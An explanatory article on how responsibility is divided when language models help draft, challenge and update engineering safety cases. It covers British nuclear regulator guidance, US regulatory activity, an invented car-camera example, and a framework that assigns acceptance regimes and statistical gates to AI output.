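# Dividing work and accountability between people and AI in safety assurance

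## Safety cases and the people who answer for them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants or build vehicles and aircraft write safety cases to satisfy themselves, and then their regulators, that they have the dangers under control. The practice is more than fifty years old, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), and the documents are often several hundred pages long.

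Language models, AI systems that produce text from instructions and supplied documents, now help to draft safety cases, look for holes in them and update them when the system they cover changes. Unlike an engineer doing the same work, a model carries no responsibility for the result, so an organisation that uses one has to settle who checks the text, who signs it and who answers for it if it is wrong. Much of the answer comes from rules that are older than the models.

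### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain, expects a safety case to lead the reader from claims, through arguments, to evidence. Its June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, gives the example claim that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products (the radioactive fragments left when atoms split), both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence for a claim like this could include calculations, test results, operating experience and reports validating the computer codes. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the fuel, it might be that the metal cladding around the fuel will hold because it fails only above a certain temperature, the fault analysis finds no anticipated fault that heats it that far, and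 experiments agree with the code used in the analysis.

ONR lets the organisation choose how to present its safety case, but two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s, draws the case as a diagram in which "goals" hold the claims, "strategies" explain how lower claims support higher ones, and "solutions" point to evidence. The notation in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* uses the three elements in its name in much the same way. Neither notation makes an argument true. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), says that the author asserts the top claim and the reader decides whether the support for it is good enough.

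Before anyone can argue that a system is safe, someone has to do a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system could cause harm, and for their causes and controls. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of the ISO 26262 standard for vehicle electronics, uses an airbag as an example. One hazard is that the airbag deploys when it shouldn't, and the matching safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that requires it. Engineers classify each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how likely people are to be exposed to it, and whether those involved could control the outcome.

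Any hazard missed in this search will also be missing from the safety case. In one of the small examples in the SCSC standard, the argument for safety is that every hazard has been eliminated, assuming that the engineers have identified all the credible ones. If they missed one, the case could be wrong even if every step under that assumption is sound.

Engineers also go looking for defeaters. A defeater is a stated doubt that would weaken or overturn a claim in a safety case if it were true. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by what they attack, and the fuel example can supply one of each:

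- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. Perhaps one anticipated fault does overheat the cladding.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the experiments used an older design of fuel.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. The cladding may stay cool in every fault and still wear through where it rubs against its supports, so a low temperature doesn't establish that it will hold.

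Teams should search deliberately for defeaters because people building an argument for safety tend to interpret the evidence in its favor. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method of that name, treats this search as an essential part of the case, to be documented as engineers document hazards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this method, a case is incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that the team should write down its reasons, especially when it dismisses a doubt, so that a reviewer can audit them later.

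### Who does what

Condition 14 of every nuclear site licence in Great Britain requires the licence holder to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. ONR's *LC 14*, the January 2026 guide to inspecting those arrangements, illustrates the division of labour well. Other industries use different job titles, but the roles are fairly similar.

The author is the engineer responsible for a part of the safety case, whether or not a model drafted it. An author who puts a claim forward asserts that it is true and that the cited evidence supports it. ONR expects authors to be suitably qualified and experienced. It also expects peer review of their work, including a check that they have identified the hazards properly, made acceptable assumptions and used recognised methods.

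The independent assessor is a competent person outside the authoring team who judges whether the safety case is adequate. For work of higher safety significance, ONR wants the assessor to be independent of the group that runs the plant as well as the group that wrote the case. Assessors answer for their own judgement, not for the design or the argument. An assessor who starts repairing the argument is becoming one of its authors.

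The approver is the named person in the dutyholder's organisation who signs the case as fit to rely on. The approver must be at an appropriate level of management and must sign before the activity starts. This signature is the most consequential because operators and maintainers will then act on the case. At a nuclear site, a nuclear safety committee also considers the higher-category cases.

The dutyholder is the organisation that has the legal duty to keep the activity safe and owns the safety case. On a licensed nuclear site, this is the licence holder. Its commitment comes from the law and the licence, so the dutyholder remains bound even if individuals below it signed carelessly.

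The regulator decides whether the case shows that the dutyholder has met, or can meet, the legal requirements. ONR's inspectors assess a sample, which they choose according to the risk, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) describes. A favourable decision therefore doesn't mean that an inspector has read every page, and it doesn't move any of the responsibility to ONR.

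How much checking a document gets depends on its safety significance. ONR says the dutyholder should grade this by the potential hazard, including any hazard that would arise if the work were badly conceived or carried out, rather than by the risk that remains if everyone does the job properly. A change that looks minor can therefore need heavy review if a mistake in it could kill someone.

### Who owns the case

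ONR says the dutyholder owns the safety case because the dutyholder has the legal duties. Within the organisation, competent people, typically those directly responsible for safety, should have the authority to prepare, maintain, implement and review the case. A company may call one of them the "safety case owner", but ONR says the legal responsibility remains with the dutyholder.

To own a safety case in this sense, the dutyholder has to understand it, including the standards behind it, its assumptions, and the operating limits that come out of it. The dutyholder also has to be able to use the case to manage risk, and has to involve the people who will work with the case. It needs the technical capability to scope, oversee, understand, and act on safety case work that others produce. If responsibility passes from one group to another, for instance from a design project to the operating team,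 ONR expects a formal handover that the new owners accept.

ONR's *The purpose, scope, and content of safety cases* (2022), one of the two guides that the 2026 guide replaced, already called for clear ownership by those with direct responsibility for safety. The draft 2026 edition of the assessment principles states more directly that the licence holder has prime responsibility for nuclear safety throughout the life of the installation and cannot delegate it. ONR consulted on that draft until 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

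In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator ONR said it wanted dutyholders to return to treating the safety case as a working tool for managing risk, and to move away from documents that exist mainly to satisfy a regulatory process. AI could easily have the opposite effect by making such documents quick to produce, which is a practical reason to insist on ownership.

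### From contractors to language models

Dutyholders have long let other people write their safety cases. Nuclear licence holders often use contractors or agency staff to produce or review them, and ONR tells its inspectors to find out where, how and to what extent. The practice has known risks. An official review after the loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 listed routine outsourcing to consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft among the failings it found. A company that asks a language model for a first draft is therefore doing something at least partly familiar, and the ownership rules apply unchanged. The dutyholder must understand the draft and be able to act on it, wherever it came from.

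A language model that drafts a safety case is not accountable in the way a contractor is. Contractors have legal, professional or functional responsibilities of their own for safety, as ONR notes in the draft principles. ONR expects the dutyholder to check a contractor's competence before, during and after the job. A consultant who signs off a bad analysis may lose a client or a professional reputation. A language model has no duty, licence or professional standing, loses nothing by being wrong, and cannot be appointed as a suitably qualified and experienced person.

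When a contractor drafts a safety case, the dutyholder's own understanding is one safeguard among several. That understanding matters more when a model writes the draft, because no second party is accountable for the individual sentences. The model's draft might well be better than a consultant's, but the engineer who adopts it is the first person in the chain who answers for it. ONR also expects the case to be open about where AI was used.

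The three jobs place different demands on that engineer. In drafting, the model turns design documents, test reports and hazard analyses into claims and arguments, and the engineer has to judge whether the evidence supports them. In challenging, the model proposes defeaters or reviews a finished argument. A weak suggestion wastes a little time, but a doubt that the model fails to raise may go unnoticed, particularly if the team treats the model's list as complete. Researchers tried this job with GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, in the 2024 work on defeaters.

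Updating a safety case means finding every part of it that a change affects. Plant modifications and revised analyses make this necessary throughout a facility's life. In ONR's experience, poor cases no longer match the actual state of the plant, or take too little account of the combined effect of many separate modifications. A model can reread hundreds of pages, a task that bores people, so updating is an attractive job to give it. But the engineer then has to check the passages the model left unchanged as well as those it rewrote.

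### An invented example: a new camera

Ardley Motors, an invented car maker, makes a model with automatic emergency braking. A radar detects an object ahead, software decides from a camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and the car brakes if a collision is imminent. The supplier has stopped making the camera, so Ardley will fit a newer one with a different sensor and lens. Ardley must revise the safety case before it sells cars with the new camera.

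The technical details can come from *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, in which Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian braking system that uses a radar and a camera. The system runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its top safety requirement is that the car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

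Each half of that requirement addresses a hazard. The "if" is there because the system might miss a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rated this hazard as very severe, but judged that the driver had a good chance of controlling the situation by braking. The "only if" is there because of ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Reducing one hazard tends to increase the other, since software that detects pedestrians more readily will usually produce more false detections too.

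They then set numerical targets for the software. For example, it had to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. It only had to do this in very easy conditions, on a rural road in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the process they followed required 34 items of documentation and evidence. Ardley's case, for a car on public roads, would be far larger.

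Ardley's evidence about the brakes probably still holds with the new camera, and perhaps its evidence about the radar. But the images that trained and tested the pedestrian software came from the old camera, so the old accuracy figures may not hold for the new one. If Ardley's system, like the one in the simulator, has a check that rejects images unlike its training data, that check also learned from the old camera's images. These problems can create hazards even if nothing malfunctions. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but don't perceive the road well enough. A camera swap raises both problems. ISO lets a company tailor the safety work to the size of a change, so Ardley doesn't have to start over, but it must justify each piece of old evidence it keeps.

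Joan Pettifer, a safety engineer at Ardley, is the author of the revised part of the case, with a language model to help her. Owen Tarrant, Ardley's head of vehicle safety, is the approver. Ines Rowe, the independent assessor, works for an outside firm and had no part in the design or the writing. The camera supplier will provide some of the evidence, under the kind of agreement that ISO 26262 requires when a car maker and its suppliers share development. Ardley is the dutyholder, and the regulator is the authority that approves the vehicle for sale.

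ONR's test of ownership works just as well for a car maker, even though ONR's rules don't bind one. Suppose the model drafts a fluent paragraph that cites the old accuracy figure in support of the new camera. Pettifer has to know where that figure came from. If she misses the error, Tarrant and Rowe could each catch it if they look at the test report as well as the paragraph.

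## What regulators say about safety cases written with AI

For nuclear sites in Great Britain, the most direct guidance on using AI in a safety case is two sentences long. The regulator, ONR, published them in June 2026 in *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors. ONR wants a safety case to be open about where and how AI contributed, and it gives drafting text, compiling arguments and safety analysis as examples of uses that can matter for safety. It also wants the dutyholder to oversee that use well enough to satisfy itself that the AI's output is fit for purpose and that safety is assured.

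According to its revision note, the guide adds "high level guidance" on AI but otherwise makes no fundamental change to the standards in the two guides it replaced. ONR describes this guidance as initial expectations that will apply until it has revised its safety assessment principles, and considers it consistent with its existing AI policy. That policy already made the dutyholder responsible for explaining transparently how any regulated system operates safely. ONR now wants similar openness about the safety case.

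ONR put the two sentences in the part of the guide about ownership, shortly after the expectation that a dutyholder can understand and act on safety case work that others produce. So an inspector who learns that a model helped with a case will probably start by asking who read the output, what they knew about the plant, and why they accepted it.

### What force the guide has

The guide is advice to inspectors and creates no legal duties. Those duties come from elsewhere, such as conditions 14 and 23 of the site licence. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The guide helps inspectors judge whether a licence holder has met such conditions.

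Most of the safety assessment principles, which the guide supports, are not law either. In the draft 2026 edition, ONR describes most of them as a source of potential good practice and words them with "should". A dutyholder may propose a different approach if it can show an equivalent safety outcome.

A licence holder that did not disclose its use of a model would therefore not break the law just by departing from the guide, but it would be taking a risk. If an inspector asked where a temperature limit came from and the author could only answer that it was in the model's draft, the inspector would have a reason to doubt the company's arrangements for producing safety cases, which the licence requires to be adequate.

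### What ONR leaves open

The two sentences don't specify how much detail a disclosure needs. One line in the introduction saying that engineers used a language model would be honest, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it which parts to check harder. A label on every sentence would add unnecessary complexity, which ONR also wants safety cases to avoid. A short statement for each main argument or analysis, saying what the model did and who accepted the result, seems a sensible compromise, though ONR hasn't said this would be enough.

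ONR's wording also leaves unclear which uses are significant enough to disclose. It covers the use of AI in general, including safety-significant use, so read literally it applies even to a model that only corrected the spelling. ONR may not have intended this, but the line between polishing and drafting is hard to draw in a safety case. If a model changes "the temperature must not exceed the limit" to "the temperature should not normally exceed the limit", the edit looks stylistic but changes an operating requirement. An author could reasonably decide what to disclose by applying the test ONR uses for grading documents, which is how much harm could follow if the work were wrong.

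ONR doesn't define "appropriate" oversight, such as how many people should check a model's output or whether they should redo any of the analysis. The rest of the guide helps a little, because its tests of a good safety case apply to every page regardless of who or what wrote it. Evidence has to be verifiable, relevant and accessible, so somebody has to open the references and confirm that they support the claims. Analytical methods have to be fit for purpose, so a model's calculation needs the same justification as any other. A model also can't replace the people who will use the case, such as the operator who knows that nobody can reach a certain valve in the time the case allows.

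### A different threshold in the draft principles

ONR has since written a second version of its expectations in the draft assessment principles, under the principle on how dutyholders produce safety cases. The sentence on oversight is nearly the same, but the dutyholder should now tell the reader about AI only where it has "a substantial influence over content or analysis".

The invented car maker from the previous section can show the difference. Suppose Joan Pettifer, the author, uses the model in four ways:

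- It corrects the grammar in the section on the brakes.
- It reorganises the argument that the new camera detects pedestrians well enough.
- It proposes twenty defeaters, and she adopts three.
- It advises her that the old radar tests are still valid, and she decides not to repeat them.

Under the June guide, the case should be open about all four uses of AI. Under the draft principles, it should still be open about the use of AI to reorganise the argument, but need not mention its use for grammar. The defeaters are harder to classify because, although three of them appear in the case, the model's list may also have influenced which doubts Pettifer never considered.

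The safety case lacks a set of tests partly because of the model's radar advice, but the model may not have written any of that section, so a search for AI-generated text might find nothing there. "Substantial influence" seems to cover this use of AI, and it should. A disclosure rule that covered only AI-written text would miss the use most likely to hurt someone in this example.

A dutyholder that discloses to the guide's broader standard will satisfy both versions, which may coexist for some time. The draft's wording could still change before ONR publishes the final principles. The guide's next scheduled review is in June 2031, though ONR can presumably amend it sooner.

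ONR's consultation on the principles did little to clarify the point. None of its 25 questions about the substance of the draft mentions AI, although several were open enough for respondents to raise it. The consultation document's summary of changes to the safety case principles does not mention AI either. ONR said it might revise the principles again after the 2026 edition.

When ONR (2025) announced the review, the plan included a phase of "artificial intelligence (AI)-enhanced drafting". This referred to ONR's own drafting of the principles and was not a policy on what dutyholders may do. ONR (2026) later confirmed that it had used AI to draft the principles, under human oversight.

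### AI inside the plant

Much of what nuclear regulators have published about AI concerns AI that does a job in the plant, rather than AI used to write safety cases. The two are easy to confuse because guidance on both discusses AI and safety cases. A safety case *for* an AI system argues that the system is safe to use, while a safety case written *with* AI may be about equipment that contains no AI, such as a crane or a cooling pump.

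The best-known international document is of the first kind. In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, this was the first time regulators from different countries had worked together on AI principles for the nuclear sector. The three regulators thought AI-specific consensus standards for nuclear work were unlikely to be ready soon, and recommended starting from existing nuclear standards while allowing for what is unusual about AI.

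The three regulators proposed managing an AI system according to how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. An engineer could try the same approach on a drafting tool, although the regulators didn't write it for that purpose. The tool's autonomy would be hard to rate, though, because it depends on how carefully the engineer reads the drafts. It is nominally low, since an engineer approves every paragraph, but if the engineer skims, the model in effect determines the content of the safety case.

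ONR's most recent large project on AI also dealt with the plant. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes seven months of workshops in which regulators and four nuclear companies discussed using machine learning to find defects in radiographs of welds and to characterise nuclear waste, including separating intermediate-level items from low-level ones. In both uses, the software learns from examples that people have labelled, does one narrow task, and stops learning before it goes into use.

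The participants built a mock safety argument around three claims: the system's requirements are well enough defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. They found no fundamental reason the two concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. However, ONR says that the report isn't a formal regulatory position and that an independent regulatory team will make any later decisions.

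The mock argument doesn't transfer well to a model that writes safety cases. For weld radiographs, engineers can state a requirement and test the software on images whose right answers they know. "Write a sound argument" is much harder to test this way because competent engineers can disagree about whether an argument is sound. The claim about the future also matters much less. The plant has to rely on the weld software for years, whereas a signed safety case doesn't change when the supplier updates the model that drafted it.

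A company might install the weld software and also use a language model to draft the safety case for it. The sandbox findings would help the company argue that the software reads radiographs reliably, but they would not be a reason to trust the draft. ONR's expectations on disclosure and oversight would apply separately to the draft.

### The United States

The NRC seems to have no counterpart to ONR's two sentences. Its page on preparing for AI in the nuclear industry, last revised on 5 November 2026, covers research, international work and a review of existing rules, but doesn't mention licence applications that AI helped to write. The NRC may have dealt with the point elsewhere. Newer statements may refer to "super intelligence", or SI, because the agency is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in its publications. *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of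 29 September led to the change and that the technology is the same.

The NRC generally looks at how companies use AI in activities it already regulates, rather than regulating AI as a technology. The ordinary requirements therefore presumably apply to the whole application, including any pages that a model drafted.

In a study begun in June 2023 and published in October 2024, the NRC examined whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could cope with AI, and found the framework generally sufficient. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025), the NRC data scientist Matthew Dennis reported that the study identified potential gaps in 71 of the guides. The gaps fall into eight categories, such as rules that assume a person will carry out an action, and test programmes that may leave out AI. The category nearest to safety case work is "special computations", which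 would matter if AI produced part of a safety analysis. None of the eight is about drafting text or putting arguments together, the other two uses that ONR names.

Dennis's working group then considered nine ways of providing guidance. It preferred options such as staff reports, interim guidance or a single regulatory guide for AI to making new rules or leaving things as they were. One reason, Dennis noted, was that without guidance both the applicant and the evaluator find it difficult to assess whether a submission is complete. This also applies to documents written with AI. The group had found it helpful to meet companies before they apply, and for now such meetings are probably the best way for an American applicant to find out what the NRC wants to know about a model's part in the work.

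The NRC almost certainly knows that companies want to write safety cases with AI. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that Microsoft presented a generative AI product that writes application documents for small modular reactors. The agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list more talks on the subject in September 2025 and March 2026, including one from Idaho National Laboratory on using AI to generate and review safety analysis reports.

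The NRC has also taken part in a trial. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that its team had used AI to turn a safety analysis document into 208 pages of a licence application in about a day. The department said a team of people would typically need four to six weeks. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC among the collaborators, with two national laboratories, Microsoft and Everstar, whose tool produced the text. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the 208 pages were a single chapter, and that an expert reviewer thought them consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first version that engineers would then revise.

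The NRC's participation in the demonstration suggests that it has no objection in principle to a model writing the first draft. Taking part does not amount to approval, though, or commit the agency to accepting an application produced in the same way. Engineers still need to check the draft and take responsibility for it.

American companies appear to have been fairly cautious so far. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025), which represents the industry, reported hundreds of uses of AI across plant departments, but saw much of the value in those that need no NRC approval. It thought regulatory applications involving generative AI were "likely a bit further out". Dennis told an American Nuclear Society meeting in June 2026 that he had been surprised by how judicious the industry was about using AI in nuclear safety (ANS, 2026).

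ONR and the NRC regulate only the nuclear industry. A company that builds aircraft, trains or offshore platforms can draw on their views, as Ardley might, but it has to ask its own regulator what that regulator will accept.

### Calls for a ban and for more guidance

Some critics think regulators should refuse safety cases written with AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues this in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*. It points out that licensing requires operators to show that they will control their facilities' risks and to take responsibility for doing so. It argues that generative AI makes mistakes in this process more likely, and cites research on how often language models produce inaccurate text.

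That research can't settle the matter by itself, because models have improved quickly and an error rate measured on an older model may no longer apply. The point about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because it holds however accurate the models become. ONR allows the use of AI but insists on oversight, which is reasonable if the oversight is real. A ban would avoid the need to check whether it is, but it would also prevent engineers from using a model to look for hazards they had missed, and it might lead some people to draft with AI without disclosing it.

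The British nuclear industry wants guidance on using generative AI, not a ban. The Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy* sets out a proposal from AI4Nuclear, an interest group that reaches more than 130 organisations. The proposal calls for guidance on the responsible use of generative AI for technical documents, modelling and safety case support, and for a joint working group of companies and regulators to keep that guidance up to date. It asks for something more specific than ONR's two sentences, which is understandable given the gaps in them.

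The government also supports wider use of AI. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended a programme to increase the use of digital technology, including AI, in safety, regulation and engineering. The government accepted this and the taskforce's 46 other recommendations in March 2026.

The most contentious part of the AI4Nuclear proposal is its vision of an industry in which proportionally fewer people work on safety cases and safety management, with AI supplementing them. The group has considered the risks, and calls for clear rules on human involvement and channels through which staff can report a conflict between an AI output and their judgement. But if a company cuts its safety team because AI has made drafting quick, the remaining engineers may have more text to check and less time to learn how the plant works. Any staff reductions would have to come from work that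 those engineers can hand over without losing the understanding that ONR expects of a dutyholder.

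## Deciding which tasks to give to a model

A company that gives safety work to a language model has to decide how it will accept the output. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, regards having an engineer review everything as cautious but too blunt. Automatic checks suit some outputs better than human review, some work should involve no AI at all, and an instruction to review everything leaves no record of what the reviewer checked or against which specification.

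Tan, an engineering researcher at Queen's University Belfast, published a framework in October 2026 for deciding how to use AI, one workflow unit at a time. A workflow unit is a piece of engineering work uniform enough for one rule to govern how AI takes part and how the company accepts its output. A familiar task often contains more than one unit. In a test report, for instance, Tan would treat the numbers and the discussion as separate units, because software can compare the numbers with the source data but an engineer has to judge whether the discussion is clear and complete.

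### Five regimes

Each workflow unit gets one regime:

- **A, automatic check.** A model produces the output, and software accepts it only if it passes a fixed, repeatable check.
- **B, statistical gate.** A model produces the output, and software accepts it if it scores above a threshold. People set the threshold beforehand by checking a sample.
- **C, human judgement.** A named, authorised person decides. The model may advise, in which case the person produces the output, or it may draft, in which case the person accepts, revises or rejects the draft.
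- **D, established tool.** The company keeps a tool it already trusts, such as a validated stress solver, because AI would add nothing worthwhile.
- **E, no AI.** Usually this means that people do the work.

The regimes guarantee different kinds of things, so their letters aren't grades. Under regime A, every accepted output satisfies the rule that the software checks, provided the software is sound. Under regime B, the error rate among accepted outputs is probably below a stated level, but any single output could be wrong. Regimes D and E only keep AI output away from certain work.

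Most of the writing in a safety case will fall under regime C, which guarantees that a release is authorised but not that it is correct. If Joan Pettifer of Ardley Motors accepts the model's advice that the old radar tests are still valid, and records her reasons, Ardley has met every condition of regime C, even if the new camera's bracket partly blocks the radar. Tan does not claim that people decide better with AI advice than without it. The advice could help, or it could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking and so miss what it omits.

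### The order of the questions

The company first splits the work into units and writes down, for each one, the requirement and the inputs it assumes. This matters because every guarantee depends on the inputs being valid. A perfect check of the wrong data establishes nothing about the car. The company then goes through these questions in order and stops at the first that settles the regime:

1. Does an established tool already do the job, with AI adding nothing of value? If so, the regime is D.
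2. Can AI contribute something useful, and do the rules allow it to? If not, the regime is E.
3. Does it make sense for the model's output to become the finished item, and does the organisation permit this? If not, the regime is C, with the model advising.
4. Is there an approved version of the requirement that software can check, and a working, sound checker? If so, the regime is A.
5. Is there an approved version of the requirement and a properly calibrated statistical gate? If so, the regime is B.
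6. If neither mechanism exists, the regime is C, with the model drafting.

Regime A requires a checker that already exists. A company that could write one but hasn't must use regime C for now, although it can record A as its target. The model's ability matters when the company decides whether to involve AI, but it doesn't affect whether a sound checker exists. Without one, a person must still make the decision, however capable the model is.

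Question 4 also depends on someone having turned the requirement into a rule, and this can go wrong even if the checker works perfectly. Ardley might require its simulator tests to represent the roads its customers drive on. Software can't check that, so an engineer instead approves a rule that the tests must cover every combination on a list of speeds, distances and lighting conditions. The list contains no children, but the checker will still pass any set of tests that covers every combination on it. Tan points out that no proof can generally establish that a rule captures a requirement written in ordinary language, and that approving the rule doesn't make it faithful.

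A model can help to write such rules, but it may lose some of the meaning. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a trial in which Gemini Pro converted 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements of subject, verb and object. In 36 of them, about 13%, the meaning changed or was partly lost. One claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations". Some of the losses occurred because the format was too simple for complex claims. The trial doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 would do, and Bloomfield's 2026 paper on automation gives no figure for a newer model.

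Tan proposes making the writing of the rule a separate workflow unit, with a person responsible for accepting it. Someone also has to be responsible for whatever the rule leaves out. If the software checks one list of parts and a reviewer reads only another, nobody checks the parts that are on neither list.

### Evidence, readiness and fallbacks

Each guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Regime A needs a sound checker, for example, and regime C needs a reviewer with real authority. The company records each condition together with one of four kinds of evidence:

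- **Proof** establishes the condition mathematically.
- **Empirical evidence** consists of data, with the statistical uncertainty that data bring.
- **Organisational evidence** is a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it.
- **Engineering evidence**, such as tests, reviews or a history of use, supports the condition without proving it.

Authority and soundness need different evidence. A manager can authorise Pettifer to accept drafts, and the record of that decision is enough to show that she has the authority, but the same manager can't make a checker sound by approving it.

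A unit is ready when there is adequate evidence for every condition. Until then, AI takes no part in it, and the company keeps using its existing process. A unit can therefore have a regime and still not be ready. For example, Ardley may have chosen regime C for a piece of drafting, but the model cannot take part until someone has settled who may accept the draft.

Companies may find that fewer of their units are ready than they expect. Tan reviewed the records of a structural analysis from April 2026, which predated the framework's controls, and found 22 items to classify, none of which was ready. Some of the checks recorded as formal or statistical verification were actually human judgements that nobody had written down. The records therefore couldn't support the guarantees, though this didn't mean that the engineering was wrong.

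The company must also declare a fallback for when the check rejects the model's output. It might let the model try again, give the job to an engineer, or refer the output to someone who can decide. Rejecting an output doesn't produce a good replacement, so the company also needs evidence that the fallback works. If Ardley plans for an engineer to take over but no engineer has time, people will be under pressure to find a reason to accept the rejected output.

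### What a statistical gate costs

Regime B suits tasks that recur in large numbers and that people can check only a sample of. Ardley has thousands of images from the new camera, and someone has to label the pedestrians in them before the images can serve as test data. A model that can read images could label them. Software would accept the labels that score above a threshold, and people would handle the rest.

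The question is how many accepted labels people must check before Ardley can rely on the others. Suppose that a fraction p of the accepted labels is wrong. If people check k of them, and the labels are independent of one another, the chance of finding no errors at all is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^k = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

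If the true error rate were higher than this bound, the sample would have contained at least one error with more than 95% probability. To lower the bound to 1%, k, the number of labels checked, must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1, so people have to check 299 labels and find no errors. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 labels with no errors. The bound is about 3/k.

This plan needs the fewest checks possible. The gate must have accepted all 299 labels, so if it accepts 60% of the model's work, Ardley needs to start with about 500. Allowing one error raises the number of accepted labels needed from 299 to 473. Ardley also has to set the threshold before looking at the sample, because choosing it from the same data changes the calculation. Checking an image takes seconds, but if each output were a page of text that took 20 minutes to check, 299 would take about 100 hours and 2,995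 about 1,000.

The result applies only to one version of the model and one population of outputs. Ardley has to calibrate again if either changes materially, and AI companies release new models every few months. The bound also applies only to the average error rate. A rate below 1% over all the images could hide a much higher rate on images of pedestrians in dark clothing, whom the braking software may be most likely to miss. Ardley would need a separate sample of those images.

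Tan also derives a condition under which a gate does at least as well as the people it replaces. Among the items the gate accepts, h is the error rate people would have had, e is the rate at which outputs break the approved rule, and g is the rate at which they satisfy the rule but miss the real requirement. If the gate accepts a share a of all items, the proportion of correct results rises by at least a × (h − e − g), so the gate does at least as well as people when h is at least e + g. Suppose the gate accepts 80% of the images, and people would have mislabelled 3% of those. If 1% of the accepted labels break the rule and 0.5% satisfy it but are still wrong, the gain is at least 0.8 × (3 − 1 − 0.5) = 1.2 percentage points.

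A gate tends to accept the easy images, on which people rarely make mistakes, so a company that used its staff's overall error rate for h would make the model look better than it is. The formula also assumes that people do as well on the rejected images as they would without a model.

Ardley can't use any of this for its argument that the new camera is safe. There will be only one such argument, and with k = 1 the formula gives a useless bound of 95%. Pooling it with arguments from earlier cars wouldn't help much, because they concern different systems and Ardley would need a trusted verdict on whether each was sound. Ardley also can't treat the paragraphs of one argument as separate outputs, because they aren't independent. A single wrong assumption about the old camera's accuracy could affect forty of them. Tan doesn't allow a company to use subjective probabilities instead. A one-off argument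 can still use the other regimes, in practice usually regime C, perhaps with automatic checks on its numbers and references.

### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the beam that carries much of the load in an aircraft's wing. The analysis had 17 workflow units, and Tan fixed the regimes, acceptance rules and tool versions before it started. One unit was in regime A and six were in regime D. The other ten were in regime C, with the model drafting in four and advising in six. Regime B was unavailable because the analysis was a one-off.

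The unit in regime A was a program to generate the spar's three-dimensional shape. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker or to an engineer-approved reference program. The checker then ran the program and measured the holes, stiffeners, areas and overall size of the result. Tan had already tested the checker on 32 cases, and it had rejected all 15 of the deliberately faulty designs among them, including one with a hole a millimetre out of place.

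The model's program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If the model had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program and run it through the same checks. By the formula for k = 1, a single pass is very weak evidence about how often the model would succeed, but regime A doesn't depend on that evidence. Ardley could give the same kind of job to a much worse model, and a sound checker would still reject any program that broke the rule.

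The calculated stress was well below the level at which the metal yields, but it failed the convergence test that Tan's rule also required. Established software put the highest relevant stress in the flange, the flat outer part of the beam, at 246.5 megapascals under the highest load, and the metal yields at 469. The software divides the part into small elements, and a trustworthy result should hardly change when the elements get smaller. This one rose from 182.6 to 246.5, a change of 26%, when the rule allowed only 5%.

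The evaluation software therefore did not mark any of the four stress criteria as passed, and left them to engineering judgement. It marked the two buckling criteria as passed because their results had converged and were well above the required margin.

The cause was a gap between the requirement and the rule. Tan had expected a misleading peak where the spar is clamped and had excluded that region in advance, but another peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load is applied. A later check suggested that the middle of the flange was fine, since its stress changed by only about 0.2%. Tan left the criteria and the verdict unchanged and recorded the gap as a limitation, although it would have been easy to exclude the second region as well and declare a pass.

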